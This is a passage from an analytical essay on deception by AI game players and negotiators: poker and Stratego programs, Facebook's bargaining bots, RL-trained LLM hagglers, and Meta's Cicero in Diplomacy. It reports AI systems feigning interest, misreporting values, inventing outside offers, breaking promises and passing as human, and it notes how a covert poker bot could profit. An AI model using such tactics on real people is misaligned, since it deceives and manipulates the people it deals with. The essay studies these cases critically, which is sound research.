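Elias told the university that Pluribus's "major strength is its ability to use mixed strategies", according to Smithsonian Magazine. He said that people try to do the same but struggle to randomize perfectly and consistently. Students who tried to write random digits in the 1950s had the same difficulty. A professional who must bluff exactly one time in three has to randomize well for hours, while a program can draw a random number each time. Pluribus also often made a play that most professionals avoid, calling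 at the end of one round and then betting first in the next.

### Stratego: bluffing with pieces

In hold'em, a player's two hidden cards can be any of 1,326 combinations. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, then tries to capture the opponent's Flag. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and the weaker one usually leaves the board.

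Stratego players bluff by moving a hidden piece as if it were a different one. A player might use a Scout, one of the weakest pieces, to chase a Colonel that the opponent has already revealed. Among the pieces that can move, only a General or a Marshal outranks a Colonel. If the Colonel attacks, it captures the Scout, but if the chaser is the Marshal, the opponent loses the Colonel. The opponent faces the same problem as a poker player deciding whether to call a bet. If only strong pieces gave chase, the Colonel should always retreat, and chasing it with a Scout would then carry no risk. Players can also do the reverse and move a strong piece timidly to invite an attack.

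*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned Stratego entirely through self-play. In games with hidden information, plain self-play tends to cycle among strategies without settling on one, as it does in the one-bet game when nobody averages the results. DeepNash's training penalizes each player for departing from a reference strategy, which makes play settle. The settled strategy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

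Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, starting from a reference strategy that shows heads 99.9% of the time. Play first settles with one player showing heads about 90% of the time and the other about 26%. As the process repeats, both players approach an even split between heads and tails.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website in April 2022 and placed third in its rankings. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that this record overstates its strength. Most strong players had left Gravon by then. Those who remained didn't know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for a program's weaknesses or to try the same trick in several games. Sokota and colleagues have an interest in the comparison because they built a rival system, Ataraxos, but the later results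 support them.

| Program and event | What the human players knew | Program's results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepNash, Gravon, 2022 | Not that they faced a program | 42 wins in 50 games |
| DeepNash, World Championship demonstration, 2023 | That they faced a program | 19 wins, 9 losses |
| Ataraxos, series against Pim Niemeijer | That they faced a program that would not adapt | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws |
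| Ataraxos, World Championship demonstration, 2025 | That they faced a program | 38 wins, 2 losses |

DeepNash's win rate fell from 84% to 68% between its two events. The opponents at the second event were also stronger, so the drop doesn't show how much the knowledge helped them.

Niemeijer has won four world titles, which is a joint record, and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. The series lasted three weeks, which gave him time to study the program between games, and he earned an extra $100 for each win. Ataraxos also won all four of its 50-game series in Barrage, a faster version with eight pieces a side, against three of the four top-ranked players. In the closest series, it beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with three draws, using a version that played the moves its network proposed without search. With search added, it beat him by 31 to 14, with five draws, even though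 he had already played 50 games against a similar opponent.

Sokota and colleagues say training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, and they estimate that training DeepNash would have cost at least $3 million at 2025 prices. During play, Ataraxos generates many guesses about the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out each candidate move against those guesses, and adjusts its strategy slightly towards the moves that did well.

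People who played Ataraxos found its pieces unusually hard to read. It used some common bluffs less than humans do, but it also made others that humans consider far too risky. The players found some of its gambles arrogant and felt it was "preternaturally lucky". An opponent who sees only one game can't easily tell a well-chosen gamble from luck. A player who never made certain bluffs would be easier to read, so a bluff that looks reckless in one game may be part of a sound mixed strategy.

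### Exploiting people or collecting on their mistakes

These programs mostly did not exploit people, because they did not adjust their play to particular opponents. Pluribus and Ataraxos played fixed strategies. Libratus changed its strategy between days, but mainly to fix its own weaknesses. The programs won because people made mistakes.

Pluribus and Ataraxos won even though their human opponents could adapt to them. Noam Brown said in Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* that Pluribus beat professionals even when they had time to observe its strategy and adjust. Vincent de Boer, a three-time Stratego world champion, considered Ataraxos's inability to adapt a large handicap in its series against Niemeijer. That inability also protected the program, because Niemeijer couldn't fake a habit to lure it into a mistake.

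A test by Sokota and colleagues shows that a program can play worse when it adapts too closely to its model of an opponent. Ataraxos's search assumes that both sides will play as its own network does, and a penalty normally keeps the chosen moves close to the network's strategy. Removing the penalty lowered the program's rating from 2218 to 1733, well below the 2095 that the network achieved without search. Without the penalty, the search exploited quirks in the network's play that other opponents didn't share.

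The difference between exploitation and equilibrium play may not matter much to the person who loses, but it affects who loses most. An exploitative program looks for the weakest player's habits and takes advantage of them, whereas an equilibrium program wins less from that player than it could.

### Whether an equilibrium bluff is deception

Park and colleagues count Pluribus's bluffing as deception, but their definition requires systematic false beliefs, and equilibrium bluffing fits it less well than it first appears to. Before any bet in the one-bet game, a caller who understands the rules and setup gives the bettor a 50% chance of holding the unbeatable hand. After an equilibrium player makes a pot-sized bet, the caller should increase that estimate to 67%. If the bettor is bluffing, the caller has become more confident of something false. But the bettor holds the unbeatable hand for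 67% of these pot-sized bets, so the caller's beliefs are accurate on average.

DeepStack calculates this kind of figure about itself. As it plays, it updates the probability of each hand it could be holding, given its actions so far. An opponent who knew its strategy would assign the same probabilities to its cards.

This defence is not enough on its own, because it would also excuse a salesman who lies one time in three, as long as everyone knew the rate. In practice, human opponents don't know a program's exact bluffing rate, and some will misjudge it. Under Tarsney's definition, which compares people's beliefs with those they would hold if fully informed, a successful bluff is deceptive in the hand where it happens. The stronger reason to treat bluffing differently from lying is that a player who bets makes no claim about their cards, and everyone who plays poker accepts that.

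Thormann's stricter standard requires a system to have something like a belief about what its opponent will wrongly conclude. Regret minimization works only with payoffs, so it doesn't need such a belief. Ataraxos is a harder case because its network receives inputs from which it could learn how its moves look to the other side. For each of its own pieces, it receives the probabilities that the opponent could assign to the piece's identity if both sides had arranged and moved their pieces at random. It also receives a record of which enemy pieces each of its pieces has threatened or fled from. Whether the network has learned how its moves look to the opponent is a question about its internal workings, which its win record can't settle.

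### Opponents who don't know they face a program

DeepNash's opponents on Gravon accepted bluffs from other people when they played Stratego, but they had not agreed to play a machine. They had little to lose, though, beyond rating points. Sokota and colleagues, by contrast, obtained informed consent from all participants in their study.

Secretly using a program at a table where people play for money would be more serious, and the published figures suggest it could be profitable. Facebook AI calculated that, at a dollar a chip, Pluribus would have won about $5 a hand, or $1,000 an hour, against five professionals at very high stakes (a $100 big blind). With a $1 big blind, the same win rate would bring in about $10 an hour. Weaker opponents would probably lose faster, and an operator could run several tables at once. Pluribus cost $144 to train and ran on one machine.

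People who lost to such a program would have trouble detecting it from their results. Moravčík and colleagues warn that even 80,000 hands may not be enough to separate two players whose skill differs considerably. At the 200 hands an hour implied by Facebook's figures, that is 400 hours of play. A poker site would have a better chance of catching the program by examining how an account plays across many hands, for instance whether its betting frequencies are steadier than a person could manage.

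## Facebook's bargaining bots and what training for better deals teaches

Unlike a poker program, which can mislead people only through its bets, a bargaining program can also use words. But it earns nothing unless the other side agrees to a deal. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained bots to bargain in ordinary English, first on examples of people bargaining and then by rewarding the bots for good deals.

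### Dividing books, hats and balls

Two players see the same set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items that add up to 10 points. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so they can't both score 10. The players exchange messages, then each separately enters the division they think they agreed on. Both score zero if the entries conflict or if the players give up, which they may do after ten turns.

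*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), which reuses this game, calls it semi-competitive because the players want different things but get nothing if they fail to cooperate. Self-play therefore doesn't lead to a strategy that is safe against every opponent, although it can in two-player poker.

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 conversations between pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers earned 15 cents per conversation, plus 5 cents for a maximum score. The pairs reached a deal 80% of the time and averaged 6.0 points per person.

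The first version of the bot only imitated these people. It was a recurrent network that learned to predict the next word of a conversation from one player's values and the words so far. It wrote fluently but compromised too easily.

The second version added reinforcement learning. It held 4,086 practice conversations with a frozen copy of the imitation bot. Training made the words it had used more likely when it scored above its running average and less likely when it scored below, with the most weight on words near the end of the conversation. After every four of these updates, the researchers ran one update of imitation training to keep the bot's English close to people's.

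The third version planned ahead instead. Before each turn, the imitation bot generated ten possible messages and simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each one. It then sent the message with the highest average score. The fourth version combined this planning with reinforcement learning.

| Version | Points against the imitation bot (bot – partner) | Deals with the imitation bot | Points against people (bot – person) | Deals with people | Points against people when they agreed |
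| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 5.4 – 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 – 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 – 7.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 – 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 – 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 – 7.5 |
| Planning | 7.3 – 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 – 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 – 7.4 |
| Both | 8.3 – 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 – 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 – 7.1 |

The combined version beat the imitation bot by 4.1 points but beat people by only 0.4. It often repeated the same demand in new words, which worked better on the imitation bot than on people, many of whom ended with nothing rather than give in. The combined version had learned to beat a simulated partner whose weaknesses people didn't fully share. Something similar happened to Ataraxos when its search fitted its own network too closely.

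The combined version was the only one to outscore its human partners, but it earned slightly fewer points than the imitation bot and clearly fewer than the bot that only planned. People averaged 4.2 points against it, compared with 5.8 against the imitation bot, mostly because more negotiations ended without a deal. If people had accepted its terms as often as they accepted the imitation bot's, they would have averaged about 5.4.

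Planning alone was better for the bot and hurt people less. In 78% of the planning bot's deals with people, neither side could have done better without the other doing worse, compared with 66% of the imitation bot's deals.

### How feigned interest works

Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" in which a bot showed interest in an item that was worth nothing to it, then gave the item up as if this were a compromise. An invented example shows how this can get the bot a better deal.

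| Items | Value of each to the bot | Value of each to the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One book | 4 | 1 |
| Two hats | 3 | 3 |
| Three balls | 0 | 1 |

If both sides were open about their values, the bot might take the book and one hat for 7 points and leave the person the other hat and the balls for 6. Suppose the bot opens by demanding the hats and the balls. The person refuses, since the book alone is worth only 1 point to them. The bot then offers all three balls, as if making a concession, in return for the book and both hats. If the person accepts, the bot scores 10 and the person scores 3.

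The person might accept because the opening demand makes the offer look fair. If they know that each side's values add up to 10 and conclude that the balls are worth 2 points each to the bot, they will think the bot is giving up 6 points and keeping 4. A split of 10 to 3 then looks to them like 4 to 3. The feigned interest moves one hat from the person to the bot without creating any value, since both divisions total 13 points.

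In the real conversation that Lewis and colleagues print, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the bot and everything else was worth zero. The bot first offered the person the only ball in exchange for the four books and both hats. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats and got them. The bot scored 10 points and the person 6. The tactic may have done this person little harm, because the hats were worth much more to the bot and the final division gave the highest possible combined score.

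### The bots that Facebook did not shut down

The project became famous in the summer of 2017, when news outlets reported that Facebook had shut down its bots because they had invented their own language. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) quotes several of the headlines and explains why they were wrong.

In some early experiments, the researchers trained both bots at once and rewarded them only for the deals they made. The reward did not favour normal English, so the bots drifted into messages such as "i i can i i i everything else". Kahn translates this as an offer to take three items and leave the rest. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, compared the drift to the shorthand that groups of people develop.

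Mike Lewis told Snopes, a fact-checking site, that there had been no panic and that the project was still running. The team had stopped those experiments because it wanted bots that could bargain with people, and then used known techniques to reward proper English. Facebook had already said in its June 2017 announcement that it froze one of the two bots during training to prevent them from drifting away from English.

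Freezing the partner may also have made it easier for the bot to profit from false signals. Unlike a copy in poker self-play, the frozen partner never changed, so it could not learn to discount demands for items worth nothing to the bot. It had also learned from people who, according to Lewis and colleagues, were generally honest.

### Learned deception or a copied habit

Lewis and colleagues wrote that their bots had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design", but the published evidence supports a weaker claim. Facebook said in its announcement that the bot discovered the tactic of feigning interest, but also that people use this tactic regularly, so the bot could have picked it up from the 5,808 conversations.

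The planning method suggests that copying and reward both contributed to the bot's feints. All ten candidate messages come from a model trained on human conversations, so a feint has to be something that model might plausibly write. The simulated scores then determine which message the bot sends. So a tactic that people used occasionally could become common without the bot inventing anything.

The combined version also sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated people. This habit probably came from the human data, in which messages that began this way usually came at the end of a conversation and the other person rarely kept bargaining. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the bot learned from this pattern that opening with agreement would help its offer succeed. A correlation in the data would be enough to produce this behavior, though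 someone reading the transcript might see it as a dirty trick.

If the reward-trained bots feigned interest much more often than both the imitation bot and the people in the data, reward would be the likely cause, but Lewis and colleagues don't report these rates. It would also help to know whether the bots demanded items they didn't value mainly when doing so improved their deals, the comparison Shkolnikov recommends. A bot that opens by asking for almost everything will sometimes ask for such items anyway.

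Feigned interest can mislead people whatever its origin. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes measuring deception by how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth, rather than by counting false statements. In the invented example, the person ends up believing that the balls are worth 2 points each to the bot when they are worth nothing. This counts as deception on both this measure and Tarsney's definition.

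Thormann's standard is harder to meet. The planning bot predicts what its partner will write next, but nothing in its design requires it to represent what the partner believes. Batra told Kahn that people tend to "ascribe intentionality and agency" to things that have mechanistic explanations. He was talking about the private language and a more recent panic over chatbots, but his warning applies equally to the claim, in a paper he co-wrote, that the bots had learned to deceive.

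Lewis and colleagues also told the participants in these trials that they were bargaining with other people, and few seemed to realize that their partner was a machine.

### Training a present-day model to bargain

Bargainers whose values are private always have some room to misreport them, so it matters whether training for profit makes them misreport more. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested this in *Used Car Salesbots?* with language models that haggled over cheap groceries such as rice and soap.

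In each round, a buyer and a seller each send a message and name a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. The buyer's reservation price (the most they would pay) is always above the seller's (the least they would accept), and the gap between them is the surplus, or total gain from a deal. If a seller would accept $1 for a bag of rice and a buyer would pay $2, the surplus is $1 and any price in between benefits both. The researchers varied whether each side knew the other's reservation price exactly or only the range it came from.

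They first tried five models without extra training: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5.2 also rated the agents' honesty in the transcripts from 0 (outright lies about the reservation price) to 4 (helpful even against the agent's own interest). A score of 1 means the agent misled without saying anything technically false, and a 2 means it withheld damaging information without misleading anyone. When one side knew both reservation prices, its average honesty score was between 1.01 and 1.26 for every model.

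The dishonesty didn't lead to better deals. Game theory predicts that the better-informed side will take most of the surplus, but with all five models the uninformed side did better. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the seller and knew both prices, it got 29% of the surplus while the uninformed buyer got 70%. The informed agents tended to move their offers towards the other side's opening price.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The reward was the share of the surplus that the trained side won, or zero if there was no deal. They trained the buyer alone, the seller alone, or a single model that played both roles against itself. The table shows the change from the untrained model under two training algorithms, GRPO and CISPO.

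| Side trained | Who knew the other's reservation price | Change in price, as a share of the surplus | Change in honesty score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer | Buyer | −0.45 (GRPO), −0.46 (CISPO) | Buyer: −0.35, −0.36 |
| Seller | Seller | +0.35, +0.47 | Seller: −0.44, −0.72 |
| Both | Neither | +0.15, +0.23 | Seller: −0.24, −0.43 |

On a bag of rice with a $1 surplus, training the buyer would lower the price by about 45 cents. Against the most aggressive seller, the untrained buyer's average share of the surplus fell from 63% to −3%, which means it paid slightly more on average than the goods were worth to it.

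That seller also closed fewer deals. Its deal rate fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 13 for the seller trained with GRPO. When a deal fails, the buyer and seller lose the surplus that the price would have divided between them. The trained sellers still earned more overall, because better prices outweighed the lost sales.

When both sides were trained, they split the surplus unevenly. Prices moved in the seller's favour both when neither side knew the other's reservation price and when only the buyer did. In the second case, the CISPO model captured 83% of the available surplus, down from 90% before training. The paper's main text reports a larger self-play loss of up to 14 percentage points, but its appendix attributes that figure to a trained seller facing an untrained buyer. The seven-point loss still shows that self-play can leave the two sides worse off in total, which can't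 happen in a zero-sum game.

#### What the honesty scores measure

The price changes are easier to interpret than the honesty scores. Miceli-Barone and colleagues give an example in which the self-trained model is selling salt worth $6.17 to the buyer. It asks for $7.00 and says it wants "a mutually agreeable deal". The messages shown are nearly as bland as the untrained model's and make no claim about the seller's reservation price, yet the judge gave this seller a 0, the score for outright lies. The conversation ran to a second round, so a lie may have come later. But the judge can see both reservation prices, so it may also be lowering scores for greedy offers.

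In some conditions of the buyer-only experiments, the seller's rated honesty also fell by about 0.1, even though the seller was not trained. The drops of 0.35 or more for trained agents appear with both algorithms and are too large to dismiss as similar drift. Training for profit probably made the agents less honest, though by less than the scores suggest if some of the change reflects tougher pricing.

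### Rewritten instructions and invented offers

An agent can also change how it bargains without any change to the underlying model. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents compete for contracts in 50 scenarios, each agent with a private profile of its real abilities, costs and limits. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only what the bidders said, and an auditor, who could check their claims against the profiles. After a session, the agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once.

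When GPT-5 had no guidance about honesty, its win rate rose from 6% to 48% after this revision, and the share of its turns containing deceptive claims rose from 64% to 78%. That share rose by 12 to 20 percentage points in all six models, though the auditor had already found at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions before any revision. Wins increased much more than deception did, so the agents probably improved their bids in other ways too.

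A single revision is too little evidence for Ying and colleagues' conclusion that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that rival strategies can't displace once it is common. Their comparison with honesty is also unclear. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract after it was told to revise its strategy towards honesty, but the paper counted more than five deceptive claims per session after that revision, compared with fewer than four after a revision without guidance. The instruction seems to have made the bids longer or denser rather than honest.

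Some lies appear without any training or revision. In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), small OpenAI models bargained over a house that the seller would sell for as little as $225,000 and the buyer would buy for up to $235,000. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations. o4-mini invented an outside offer or similar alternative 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5% of the time, compared with 3% for people in the same scenario. These differences could easily be due to chance. The models invented alternatives more often when the prompts left out details about the house and recent sales nearby, perhaps because they had fewer true arguments to use.

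The human figure shows that people invent outside offers too. Language models learn from human writing, so they may have copied this tactic, as the 2017 bots may have copied feigned interest. The clearest evidence that reward has an effect beyond copying comes from Miceli-Barone and colleagues, who compared the same model before and after training.

These newer results come mostly from machines bargaining with machines, so they give little idea of how much a trained negotiator would win from people. The buyer in the grocery experiments was an especially easy target. In the printed salt example, the untrained version opened by bidding its full $6.17, and in other trials it paid more than its limit. Most shoppers would buy the salt elsewhere, but they can't see a seller's costs, so they might be no better than the model at recognizing a false claim about those costs.

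## Cicero in Diplomacy: promises made to human players and broken

Facebook's bargaining bots made a single deal with each partner, but people playing the board game Diplomacy bargain with the same opponents for hours, so a player who breaks a promise has to keep dealing with the person they made it to. In 2022 Meta (formerly Facebook) entered Cicero in an online Diplomacy league. Its developers described it as "largely honest and helpful", but Park and colleagues read its game transcripts and called it "an expert liar". Much of this disagreement is about how Cicero was built.

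### The game

Meta describes Diplomacy as a combination of the board game Risk, poker and the television show Survivor. Seven players each control a European power, starting in 1901, and fight over 34 regions called supply centres. A player who holds 18 of them wins outright. Each turn, the players talk privately in pairs and then submit their orders simultaneously. A unit can move, stay where it is or support another unit, including another player's. When two equally supported units try to enter the same region, usually neither succeeds, so players make little progress without allies. No agreement is binding, so a neighbour who has promised support may attack instead.

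### How Cicero tied its messages to its plans

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) explains that Cicero combined a language model that wrote messages with a planning module that chose moves. The link between them was the "intent", a set of planned moves for Cicero and for the player it was writing to. If the intent had Cicero's army moving into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the language model might write a message asking for that support.

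The language model learned from 40,408 webDiplomacy.net games containing 12.9 million messages. These records show what players wrote and how they moved, but not which moves they had in mind as they wrote. The developers couldn't simply pair each message with the sender's later moves, because the sender might have lied or changed plans. If "I'll support you" was often paired with an attack, the language model could learn to write it when Cicero was about to attack.

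They therefore trained another model to work out which moves each message implied, using only turns in which players seemed to have told the truth. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) explains that they found these turns by estimating how likely someone was to open the following turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores and called the rest "truthful". With this and two other improvements, the inferred moves matched the content of test messages 97% of the time, up from 77%.

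The truthful subset had a narrower role than Park and colleagues suggest when they present it as part of Meta's effort to make Cicero honest. The language model learned from messages throughout the records, including lies, but a lie such as "I'll support you" was labeled with a supporting move. The model learned to write that sentence when the intent contained support, so Cicero's honesty depended on the intents it received during play.

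For Cicero's own move in the current turn, the intent was the move it planned to make. For the other player's move, Cicero picked whichever of that player's fairly likely moves was best for Cicero. A model of human play, not the planning module, supplied the moves for later turns, so a promise about next year could reflect what people usually say at that point in a game rather than anything Cicero had planned.

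### Weighing a better move against a promise

To choose its own moves, Cicero first had to predict everyone else's. A model that only imitates people is easy to mislead, while one trained only by self-play may expect moves that people would never make. Cicero used a method called piKL to combine the two approaches. The method assumes that each player i chooses a policy π_i, which gives a probability to every possible set of orders, so as to maximize

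U_i(π_i, π_−i) = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here u_i is the score that player i can expect, given the other players' policies π_−i. The policy τ_i is the imitation model's prediction of what a person in that position would do after the conversation so far. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π_i departs from τ_i, and λ sets the size of the penalty for departing. Each player therefore seeks a high score but is penalized for playing unlike a typical person.

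Suppose the imitation model gives a neighbour a 90% chance of keeping a promise and a 10% chance of attacking. Attacking would raise the neighbour's expected score by 0.02, on a scale where an outright win scores 1. The method multiplies the odds of an attack by e^(0.02/λ), which raises the predicted chance of an attack to 12% if λ is 0.1 and to 45% if λ is 0.01. Cicero used values of λ from roughly 0.001 to 0.3 to allow for both people who keep their word and people who break it when they would gain by doing so.

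For its own move, Cicero chose the action with the highest value of u + λ ln τ, where u is its expected share of the score, τ is the probability the imitation model gives the action, and λ is 0.003. Suppose the imitation model expects a person in Cicero's position to keep a promise 99% of the time and to attack 1% of the time. The penalty for attacking is then 0.003 × ln 99, or about 0.014, so Cicero will break the promise if doing so adds more than 1.4 percentage points to its expected share of the score. An average player's share is 14.3%. Bakhtin and colleagues kept λ low here so that Cicero could depart from typical human play when it found a better move.

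The expected scores came from a model whose inputs were the board and recent moves, but no messages, so it could not directly account for the trust that a betrayal would lose. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not model how its messages would affect its relationships over a whole game.

### Changing plans and withholding them

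Cicero recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message, and played the latest version at the end of the turn. For example, while playing France, it might tell England that it will support an English move, and plan to do so at the time. If Germany then offers a joint attack on England that is worth more, Cicero's plan changes, but nothing in its design requires it to correct what it told England.

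The league's short turns made this more likely. According to Brown and colleagues, a separate machine handled the conversation with each opponent, and only messages from that opponent could interrupt it, so a message to England could be slightly out of date if Germany had just written.

Cicero also checked its messages before sending them. One check rejected messages that made its planned move look less likely. In a test, this check caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan, but there were only 20 such messages, so the true rate could be quite different.

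Being truthful about the current plan created another problem, because Cicero might tell an opponent where it was about to attack. The developers dealt with this through a value-based filter:

1. The language model wrote eight possible messages.
2. For each one, Cicero predicted how the recipient would play after reading it.
3. Cicero calculated the expected score of its own planned move against that play.
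4. If the best and worst messages differed by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of at least 1.1, Cicero dropped the three worst and chose at random from the other five.

The developers set these thresholds so that the filter would act about 15% of the time. Diplomacy experts compared messages the filter had kept with messages it had dropped, and when they had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time.

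If Cicero is about to invade Belgium, a message that mentions the invasion will lead the defender to prepare, so the filter will probably rank it among the three worst and remove it. The filter will keep a friendly remark about Russia. It can therefore hide a hostile plan without Cicero making a false statement, and human players hide their attacks too.

### Results in the league

Cicero played 40 games between 19 August and 13 October 2022, with five minutes for negotiation each turn. It faced 82 people and sent 5,277 messages. Games ended after the turns for the in-game year 1908, and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held.

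Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. Because the six opponents shared whatever Cicero didn't win, a fairer comparison is with the 14.3% that each of seven equal players would average. Cicero scored about 1.8 times that. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The person who ranked first in that group averaged 35% over 11 games.

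Cicero's moves probably contributed more to these results than its diplomacy did. Brown and colleagues counted how often players successfully coordinated a supported move with a partner. Cicero did this 2.6 times per game, compared with 3.5 for the people at the same tables. It would have done so about 2.1 times if it had kept to the orders it planned before negotiating, so the negotiations helped somewhat.

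### What the players were not told

The webDiplomacy site tells users that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes include AI players, but nobody told Cicero's opponents that their own games included one. Brown and colleagues say this was because they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and because they expected players who knew to treat it differently. In an earlier experiment without dialogue, several players had said they tried to identify the program so that they could attack it.

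Meta told all the participants about the experiment only after it ended, so they had no say in whether they took part. It then offered them ways to contact the researchers and asked for permission to publish their conversations.

The worry about biased treatment is reasonable, because success in Diplomacy depends on other people's willingness to cooperate, and any disclosure rule would have that drawback. But the same worry shows that the information mattered to the players, some of whom would have made different choices if they had known Cicero was an AI. Wanting to see whether Cicero could pass as human is a weaker reason for not telling them, because the experiment then aims to make people believe something false.

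Cicero passed as human. No message during the games suggested that anyone suspected a program, although one player raised the possibility in a chat after a game. Like DeepNash's opponents on Gravon, these players had little reason to look for one.

### Park and colleagues' charge

Park and colleagues went through the published transcripts and set them against two statements from Meta. One was the description of Cicero as largely honest and helpful. The other came from Mike Lewis, who had also worked on the 2017 bargaining bots and who said that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. Park and colleagues accuse Cicero of planned deception, betrayal and outright lies:

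- **The North Sea.** Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.
- **The demilitarized zone.** Also as France, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone between them free of troops, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.
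- **The attack on Russia.** As Austria, Cicero attacked a human player with whom it had a non-aggression agreement. Asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to "take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and stab" it.
- **The girlfriend.** This is the message in which Cicero blamed a server outage on a phone call with its girlfriend.

Cicero won the game with the North Sea and demilitarized-zone exchanges, holding more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Park and colleagues say the deception helped it win, but Cicero was strong enough to win many games without deception.

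### Which transcripts the design explains

Re-planning is a good explanation for the broken agreement on the demilitarized zone. Cicero could have agreed to the zone while its plan was peaceful and then found a better plan that involved Germany. The attack on Russia fits Cicero's design even more closely, because a non-aggression agreement covers future turns, which Cicero did not plan when it wrote messages. On each new turn, a fairly small gain was enough to outweigh the agreement.

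These are still broken commitments, and they make Lewis's statement hard to defend. Cicero may not have intended to betray Russia when it made the agreement, but its developers built a planner that would abandon an agreed move whenever it found a sufficiently better one.

Cicero may have predicted an attack from Russia, since it predicted everyone's moves. However, Bakhtin and colleagues say that intents gave them little control over how Cicero explained its actions. The language model probably gave Russia a reason that a human player might give, which could have been true only by luck.

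Re-planning explains the North Sea exchange much less well because, as Park and colleagues point out, Cicero had already made its deal with Germany when it reassured England. The value filter could explain why England received no warning, but not why Cicero promised to protect England, since the filter only removes messages.

Other parts of the design might explain the promise. If Cicero planned the attack for a later turn, its intent for the current turn could have been peaceful. A promise to help "if anyone invades" is also conditional, and an intent can only list definite moves. Or the message may have contradicted the plan without the check catching it. We can't tell which explanation is right without the intents behind each message, which the transcripts don't show.

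The North Sea exchange is the best evidence for Park and colleagues' charge, though it doesn't prove that Cicero planned to deceive. In one respect, Cicero's design supports the charge more than they say. If the eight possible messages included falsehoods, the value filter would tend to keep one that reassured England into leaving itself undefended and drop one that alarmed it. Falsehoods that helped Cicero were therefore more likely to survive than falsehoods that hurt it, which is the pattern Shkolnikov's test is meant to detect.

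The filter also brings Cicero closer than the poker programs or the 2017 bots to Thormann's stricter standard. It evaluated a message by predicting how the listener would act after reading it, and Brown and colleagues write that they made messages "affect outcomes only through beliefs". But Cicero did not separately represent whether those beliefs would be true.

Cicero's planning doesn't explain the girlfriend message. Brown and colleagues report that the language model tended to invent personal details because human players often mention theirs. They blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", to prevent this, but this message got through. It resembles Thormann's seahorse emoji more than a strategic lie. But Meta had chosen to let Cicero pass as human, and a program that imitates people's small talk will keep reinforcing that false impression whether or not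 anyone plans it.

The North Sea and Russia exchanges would be unremarkable between two people, since Diplomacy allows backstabbing. The girlfriend message has no such excuse.

### Counting lies and broken commitments

A few transcripts from 40 games can't show how often Cicero misled people, or whether it did so more than people mislead each other. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure this in 24 new games. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the other places. The human players earned at least $70 for about three hours of play. They knew that they would face a program but not which opponents it controlled.

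Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. They held 99 of the 168 places, so if everyone had been equally good, they would have won about 14 games on average, and 20 or more only about 1% of the time. The gap between Cicero and the human players depended on the country. People playing Austria finished with an average of 1.0 supply centres, compared with 7.9 for Cicero, but the two were almost level when playing Italy.

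People marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and each message they received as true or a lie. The researchers also used software to translate messages into a formal record of the moves mentioned, compare that record with the moves players made, and flag broken commitments. They took the concept of a broken commitment from *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022), a study of Diplomacy programs that negotiate contracts.

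| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken commitments | Marked as lies by the sender | Judged to be lies by the recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | Not applicable | 1,005 (14.4%) |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 273 (5.3%) | Not applicable |
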